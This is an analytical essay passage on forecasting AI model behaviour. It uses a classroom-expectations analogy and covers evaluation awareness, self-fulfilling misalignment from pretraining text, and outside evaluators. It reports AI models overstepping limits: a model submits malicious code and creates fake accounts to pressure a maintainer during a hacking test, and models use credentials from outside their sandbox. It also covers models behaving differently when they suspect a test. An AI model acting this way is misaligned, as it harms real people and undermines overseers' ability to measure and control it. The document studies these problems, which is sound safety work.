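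The simulation was more accurate than the old rates on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was no better. A calculation from the published rates puts the median error at a factor of about 1.5 for both methods. Earlier behaviour predicted later behaviour fairly well because much of it stayed the same, but the simulation was more accurate on eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates had really changed.

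Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of .91, on a logarithmic scale, between forecast and real rates across three releases. A high correlation is limited evidence of foresight, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always more common than others and any sensible forecast will reflect this. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is .88 for the simulation and .87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

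In a regression like those in the classroom studies, with both the simulation's forecast and the old model's record as predictors, the forecast has a path coefficient of about .5. With only 20 behaviours, the margin of error is about as large as the coefficient, so the true value could be near zero. The coefficient can't reflect the forecast's influence on the new model, because OpenAI had already released that model when the researchers fixed the forecast. It would have to reflect information about the new model that the old model's record didn't contain. Classroom researchers can't so easily separate a teacher's influence on students from the teacher's knowledge of them.

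#### What went wrong in the worst forecasts?

The researchers estimate that the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold if the simulated setting had matched the real one perfectly, so the old conversations were not the main problem. They suspect a mismatch in how they generated the replies, which they have since fixed.

Tools are a more lasting difficulty, because a model that edits files or sends requests can't safely be run on live systems before its release. The researchers had another model simulate the tools' responses, with access to the original conversation, the code and similar past responses. When a judge model was shown a real run and a simulated one, it mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, which is close to chance. This shows that the simulation looks realistic, but not that it accurately predicts what the model will do.

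Rates of misbehaviour often varied more from week to week within a single release than between one model and the next, partly because OpenAI changed the model's instructions during that time. Forecasts for the same new model may therefore differ depending on whether they use data from January or March.

Outsiders can't see OpenAI's private conversations, so the researchers repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose only from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold, although OpenAI had seen little reason to expect such old chats to work.

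In everyday chat, developers can often predict the rate of a known misbehaviour to within a factor of two. That finding comes from one company and one family of closely related models, and it might not hold for a model with new abilities.

### Can developers forecast behaviour too rare to have seen?

A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by estimating the probability that the model gives a harmful answer to each test question. Most of these probabilities are tiny, but the rate at which higher ones become rarer makes it possible to extrapolate to more conversations than were tested.

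For example, suppose that one question in 100 has at least a 0.01% chance of drawing a harmful answer, and one in 1,000 has at least a 0.1% chance. If the pattern continues, one in 10,000 has at least a 1% chance, and one in 100,000 at least a 10% chance. The developer has never seen a question that dangerous, but can expect one to arrive once the model has answered 100,000. The chance that at least one arrives among *n* questions is

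1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

where *p* is the share of questions that are this dangerous. With *p* at one in 100,000 and *n* at 100,000, it is about 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for up to 1,000 times as many questions as they had evaluated. They did not test how accurate the forecasts are when users start asking different kinds of question, which is when a new model is most likely to surprise its developer.

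*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) used the same branch of statistics, extreme value theory. The researchers took 309 harmful requests, each in 25 wordings, estimated the risk on a random 30% of the 7,725 versions, and found that this reliably forecast the risk on the other 70%. This was an easy test, because the second group was only a little over twice the size of the first, and with a random split nearly every request in it would also have appeared in the first group in a different wording.

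Both methods forecast the behaviour of a model that researchers can already query. Neither uses an old model's rare failures to predict a new model's, so there is almost no scored evidence on how well such predictions work.

### When one model was a poor guide to the next

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found that Claude Mythos 5 had gone far beyond its instructions in a hacking exercise. The model had to retrieve data from a simulated network, but it also had access to the real internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), it took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, described by AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. No real-world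 harm followed.

Anthropic changed its expectations after this and other incidents in cybersecurity tests. Its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low".

The next surprise was an improvement. Anthropic tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off environment that is supposed to contain a model. Mythos 5 had used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026). Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, also reports the improvement. A prediction that Mythos 5.2 would do this as often as Mythos 5 would have been too high by a factor of more than 12,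 well beyond the typical error for ChatGPT.

But the figure for Claude Opus 5.5, a more recent model than Mythos 5, was 3.3%, so a prediction based on Opus 5.5 would have been almost exactly right. A new model has several predecessors, and the developer has to judge which one it will most resemble. Developers also try to train out bad behaviour they find, so a high rate in one model can be a reason to expect a lower rate in the next.

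### What if the model suspects a test?

The drop from 39% to 3.1% may not reflect a real improvement. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a disagreement between Anthropic and AISI about why models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better. One explanation is better training, and the other is that the newer models more often realised they were being tested.

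This is mainly a problem for forecasts of conduct. A student can easily behave well while an inspector is in the room, but can't fake knowing fractions in an exam. Similarly, a model can't display an ability it lacks, although it might hide one it has during a test.

Models have many cues for telling tests from real use. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled 99 to 100% of the traditional test transcripts and about 5% of the real conversations as tests. This measures what the model can detect when asked, which may be more than it notices by itself. In 96% of cases in AISI's testing, though, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

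The model could consider that it might be in a test without acting on that possibility. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, LessWrong contributor cheema (2026) points to a stricter measure. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity during its audits and judged that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. Cheema objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about whether this made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

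A rough calculation shows how much depends on the choice between these two figures. Suppose that a model never breaks out when it suspects a test, and that Mythos 5 was suspicious in 35% of the sandbox scenarios, like Mythos 5.1 in the audits. Its 39% then came entirely from the other 65%, so it broke out in 60% of the scenarios where it suspected nothing. If Mythos 5.2 had the same tendency, the expected rates would be:

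- with suspicion in 43% of scenarios: .57 × 60%, or about 34%
- with suspicion in 96% of scenarios: .04 × 60%, or about 2.4%

Anthropic observed 3.1%. If the lower figure for suspicion is right, test awareness explains hardly any of the improvement, and training must explain the rest. If the higher figure is right, test awareness could explain all of it, and Mythos 5.2 might behave no better than Mythos 5 when it thinks nobody is checking. Both figures come from tests other than the sandbox one, and few models are likely to behave perfectly whenever they are suspicious, so the share that test awareness explains is probably somewhere in between.

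A model's suspicion that it is being tested could also make its conduct look worse than it is, because a model that believes its targets are imaginary has less reason to hold back. In the four incidents that Anthropic found in its own records, the test's instructions said that Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the setup had connected it to the real internet.

Replaying real conversations avoids most of this problem. GPT-5.2 classified about 5% of the simulated conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real ones. But ordinary chats seldom give a model the chance to do anything as serious as what Mythos 5 did in AISI's exercise, and the staged scenarios that do are the ones it is most likely to recognise as tests. AISI does not expect better monitoring to help much in the meantime. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill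 and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that let people oversee AI agents are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated in May.

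## What would the classroom pattern imply for AI developers' expectations?

The classroom researchers studied teachers and children, not AI. Applying their results to AI developers is an argument by analogy, so its strength depends on how closely developers resemble teachers and AI systems resemble children.

| In the classroom | At an AI developer |
|---|---|
| A student's earlier marks and test scores | The measured behaviour of earlier models |
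| The teacher's October rating | The developer's forecast of how the new model will behave |
| A June test that somebody else sets and marks | An evaluation that an independent body designs and scores |
| The teacher's own June grade | An evaluation that the developer designs and scores |

A forecast here can be a written number or just an assumption that the company plans around.

Developers write and score many of their own safety tests, much as a teacher grades her own students. A developer that expects no sabotage may write few tests for it and read ambiguous transcripts charitably. It will then find little sabotage, and its expectation will look right even though it had no effect on the model. This corresponds to what Jussim calls perceptual bias.

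### A forecast can come true without causing anything

Suppose a developer's last three models flattered their users, and a researcher at the company predicts that the next one will too. She tells nobody, and the new model does flatter its users. Her prediction came true because whatever made the earlier models flatter people, perhaps training that rewarded agreeable answers, was still there.

This part of the classroom argument also applies to AI developers because it doesn't depend on the subjects being children. When a forecast based on a track record turns out right, the match alone is no evidence that the forecast caused the result. To show that it did, one would need evidence that the forecast changed how the company trained the model. OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4 had little chance to do that, because the researchers finalised them only after the model's release.

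Most forecasts are shared, though, rather than sealed in envelopes. If the researcher tells her colleagues that flattery is a mild and familiar problem, they may spend the month on something else, and the next model may flatter people partly for that reason, which would be a sustaining effect. Her colleagues would be wrong to conclude from her accurate forecast that the flattery was bound to happen.

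### Why the classroom percentages don't carry over

In the classroom, accuracy explains most of the correlation between expectations and results because of the sizes of the weights, which could be quite different at an AI company. Suppose somebody collected a developer's forecasts for many behaviours and many models, and found that they followed the record as closely as teachers' ratings do in the worked example, with r(E,P) = .70. But suppose that the forecast and the record had equal weights of .40 in predicting how new models behaved. The raw correlation would be

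r(E,Y) = .40 + .40 × .70 = .68

and accuracy would account for only .28 of it, or 41%.

| | Worked classroom example | Developer with equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between expectation and record | .70 | .70 |
| Weight of the record | .647 | .40 |
| Weight of the expectation | .147 | .40 |
| Raw correlation | .60 | .68 |
| Accuracy share | 75% | 41% |

The developer's forecasts match the outcomes better than the teachers' ratings do, but less of the match comes from knowing what would have happened anyway. In North Carolina the raw correlation was also .68, but accuracy accounted for about 92% of it in the strictest comparison, so the share due to accuracy can vary widely among correlations of that size.

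With r(E,P) at .70, accuracy explains less than half of the correlation when the forecast's weight is more than 70% of the record's. The two weights of .40 are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for any developer. Quoting "two thirds to three quarters" as a general fact about expectations would be a mistake.

Even in the equal-weights example, self-fulfilling prophecy in Merton's sense, which starts with a false forecast, could account for only 30% of the raw correlation. The record explains 49% of the variation in forecasts, so about .20 of the forecast's .40 comes from the part that agreed with the record. Only the other .20 could come from false forecasts.

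### How models differ from students

Nora in June is the same girl her teacher met in September, and she still knows most of what she knew then. A new AI model may be a further-trained version of the last one, or the developer may have started again with different data and a different design. The earlier record could therefore deserve a lot of weight for one release and little for the next. For example, Mythos 5's results in sandbox tests would have been a poor guide to Mythos 5.2's.

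Developers also control much more of what their models learn than teachers do with their students. Nora's teacher sees her for only part of the day, and Nora also learns from parents, friends and other teachers. A developer chooses the text a model learns from, the answers that training rewards and the instructions it runs under, so a developer's expectation could have a far larger effect than the classroom path coefficients of .10 to .20.

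That control is different from the influence of an expectation. If the company would have made the same choices whatever it had forecast, the forecast had no influence, however much those choices matter. A strong case for influence would need evidence that the forecast changed a decision, for example that a team dropped some safety training because it expected good behaviour.

Raudenbush found that planted expectations had almost no effect once teachers had known their students for about two weeks. The concern is greater for a developer because it has to choose much of its training data before there is a new model to observe. It bases those choices on old evidence and has little to check its forecast against. Monitoring during training can correct some of the mistakes later.

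#### Forecasts that prevent themselves

Developers often forecast problems in order to prevent them. If a company expects its next model to deceive people, it will probably add training against deception, and the forecast will look less accurate the better that training works.

In the equation, this gives the forecast a negative weight. With a weight of .60 for the record, −.30 for the forecast and the same .70 between them, the raw correlation is

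r(E,Y) = −.30 + .60 × .70 = .12

Without the preventive work, the correlation would have been .42. The formula for the accuracy share gives .42 / .12, or 350%, which is meaningless as a share. The developer knew a fair amount about its models and had acted on that knowledge, but someone who looked only at the .12 would think it knew almost nothing.

Teachers also try to prevent outcomes they predict, as when they expect Daniel to struggle and give him extra lessons. But in the naturalistic studies, students whom teachers rated higher than their records predicted usually went on to do slightly better, so prevention wasn't the stronger effect on average. It might be at an AI company, at least for the dangers the company takes seriously. Forecasts of danger might tend to lead to precautions that prevent it, while forecasts of safety lead to complacency, and the two effects could cancel out in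 an average.

#### Too few models

A developer may have only ten comparable models. Under the assumptions used earlier for Michigan, a path coefficient would then have to reach about .8 to be statistically significant, compared with .04 for the 1,731 students in the larger Michigan study.

Measuring 20 behaviours in each model helps less than it seems, because those behaviours result from the same training, just as students in one class share a teacher. Pooling data from several companies would add models, but the companies train and test their models differently.

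### Can text about AI make itself true?

A language model starts by learning to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, a stage known as pretraining. Some of that text is about AI, including science fiction about treacherous machines and research papers about how models might deceive people. The model is therefore exposed to expectations about AI from the start of its training, whereas children don't usually read their teachers' reports before starting school. If the model learns from the text about AI what an AI is supposed to be like, it might behave accordingly.

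Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this idea, which they call self-fulfilling misalignment. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters each, small by current standards, which differed only in the text about AI in their training data:

- The baseline model learned from ordinary web text.
- For the filtered model, the researchers removed nearly all discussion of AI. Their blocklist flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, which they replaced with repeats of other text.
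- The third model learned from the ordinary text plus artificial documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and does the wrong thing.
- The fourth had the same amount of extra text, but in these documents the AI does the right thing.

The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and two possible actions. In one question, the model designs its own successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The wrong, or "misaligned", answer was always one that would help an AI with almost any goal of its own. The researchers drew 2,671 of the questions from articles and similar sources and based the artificial documents on these questions. They drew the other 1,503 from textbooks and wrote no documents about them.

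| Text about AI in the training data | Misaligned answers, article questions | Misaligned answers, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Almost none | 31% | 22% |
| Extra stories of misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra stories of aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The experiment by Tice and colleagues is closer to the Pygmalion experiment than to the Michigan studies. They chose what each model would read without regard to how it was likely to behave, so the differences can't reflect prior knowledge of the models. As with Pygmalion, the effect may be larger or smaller for the expectations people actually hold.

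#### How strong is the evidence?

The good examples had a much bigger effect than the bad ones. Stories of misaligned AI raised misaligned answers by only six percentage points on the questions they were based on, and did not raise them on the textbook questions. A model that picked answers at random would get about 50%, so 51% is hard to distinguish from guessing.

The better evidence that existing writing about AI does harm is the drop from 45% to 31% in the filtered model. But the blocklist removed general discussion of AI as well as the frightening stories, so the comparison can't show that pessimism caused the harm.

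The fall to 9% is striking, though the training came close to teaching the model the test questions. For each article question, about 2,800 documents showed an AI facing a similar situation and choosing well. But the model did just as well on the textbook questions, which had no such documents, so this overlap alone doesn't explain the result. The textbook questions were still two-choice questions about AI safety, in the same format.

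Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. When the researchers also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the baseline model gave misaligned answers 34% of the time and the one with good examples 9%. The model with bad examples now did better than the baseline, so only the helpful prophecy lasted through post-training in this comparison. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to remove.

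The researchers trained only one model of each kind, because a single run took around 20,000 hours on an advanced chip. Their margins of error reflect changes in the wording of the prompts and don't measure how much the results would vary if they repeated the same training. The models were too small to carry out long tasks with tools, and their post-training left out the reinforcement learning on reasoning problems that leading developers now use.

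#### OpenAI's partial replication

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* fills some of these gaps. In March 2026, researchers there made three versions of a model the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. They trained one on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about aligned AI, another on 230,000 about misaligned AI, and gave the third no extra text. All three then had the same reasoning training and no safety training.

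On the original two-choice questions, the versions ranked in the expected order, but with smaller gaps. On seven chat tests, the two kinds of document usually led to similar results. The good examples led to better results on a test of whether the model would blackmail somebody, and the bad examples led to better results on a test of concern for people's long-term well-being. On tests in which the model acted as an agent, such as writing code for an impossible task, the three versions did not differ significantly on average.

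Both versions with extra documents did at least as well on every chat test as the version without them. This doesn't look like a self-fulfilling prophecy, which should push behaviour in the direction it predicts. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have made alignment more prominent to the model, regardless of how the stories ended. It also raises the possibility that such documents make models better at noticing tests.

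The researchers also say that 340 million tokens (words or pieces of words) may have been too little text. But Tice and colleagues found a clear effect with about 500 million tokens in the last 1% of a model's basic training, so the amount alone may not explain the difference, unless larger models need more. The reasoning training and the more realistic tests are at least equally plausible explanations.

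Text about AI can therefore change how a model answers questions that resemble the text. Only one of these two experiments tested agents, and it found no reliable change in what they did.

#### Would a developer's own forecast have this effect?

The artificial documents were stories, news articles and papers about AI in general, and none was a developer's forecast of its own model. A published forecast could reach a model in the same way if it ended up in later training data, but it would add far less text. Tice and colleagues added about 5.5 billion tokens. A risk report of 100,000 words is about 130,000 tokens, so it would take more than 40,000 such reports to match that amount. Matching the smaller amount added at the end of training would take nearly 4,000.

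Commentary on the reports would add to the total, but fiction and journalism about AI are far more plentiful than either. Still, if a developer's expectations influence its models, they probably do so mainly through its decisions about training, which these experiments didn't test.

### Could outside evaluators serve as standardized tests?

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began giving outside evaluators more access to their models and records. That access might expose a developer's bias the way standardized tests expose a teacher's.

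Suppose a developer forecasts that deception will fall from 10% of test conversations to 4%. Its own evaluation finds 4%, but an outside evaluation finds 7%, so half of the improvement appears only in the developer's results. That half could come from perceptual bias, or the outside evaluators may have chosen harder situations, just as school tests and grades measure partly different things.

Outsiders can't tell in this way whether the forecast correctly predicted the model's behaviour or helped cause it. They would find the same behaviour if the forecast had led the company to change the model.

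#### Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had started giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it wants outsiders to see the evidence and report their conclusions. It says evaluators need expertise and shouldn't own shares in the company.

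According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices and have about as much access as its own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require them to redact certain categories of sensitive information, and it decides what belongs in those categories.

An earlier case shows what a second reader can add. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

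*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a related difference between the public and private versions of a report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The public version said "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR had read, put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

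A teacher who writes "below average" for a score half a mark under the line is telling the truth, though a second marker might word it differently. Anthropic's wording was also literally correct, and the company thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. One borderline case isn't enough to establish a bias, and this one concerned the pace of research, not how a model behaves. METR also worked from Anthropic's own figures, so its review was closer to a second reading of the same data than to a new test.

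Outsiders may also be unable to share their evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to protect information that could help other developers move faster. Readers can compare METR's verdict with Anthropic's, but they have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

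#### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, names four outside groups: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's project is the closest parallel to checking a teacher's grades, because it examines the tests themselves. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will spend six weeks studying how well OpenAI's internal evaluations detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing what the task intended. They will see transcripts from earlier tests and can run some of their own.

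*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of METR's task, which includes looking for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed in its largest reinforcement learning run. This could catch the kind of bias that comes from not looking for failures. Goodfire's work is less like an independent test because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

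Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project by six people. They will study whether training encourages models to subvert their developers' controls, whether tests can provoke this, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

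OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access". Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) say the company has not delivered it. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that the evaluators have narrow assignments and can't read the staff's internal messages, and that only two of the groups seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce itself says that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

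#### How standard are these tests?

A standardized test gives students in different classrooms the same questions under the same conditions, so a school can compare their scores. The new evaluators have different assignments, access and rules about what they may publish. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, said in remarks reported by EconoTimes that nobody can easily compare evaluators' results when their methods are inconsistent. She added that a weaker model may beat a stronger one if the software around it is better.

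Evaluators who work inside a company may also come to share its expectations. An examiner who marks Nora's paper without knowing her name can't be influenced by her teacher's opinion. METR read Anthropic's own risk assessment before reviewing it, and Transluce will read OpenAI's arguments for why its models are safe. They need these documents to do the work, but their reviews would be a stronger check if, before reading them, they wrote down their own ratings of the models' behaviour.

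Transluce isn't taking payment from OpenAI, which helps its independence. But OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant its requests for more access. Transluce will say publicly which requests OpenAI turned down. It will also have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but the agreement forbids it to publish results about such models. Those results will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which receives the full report.
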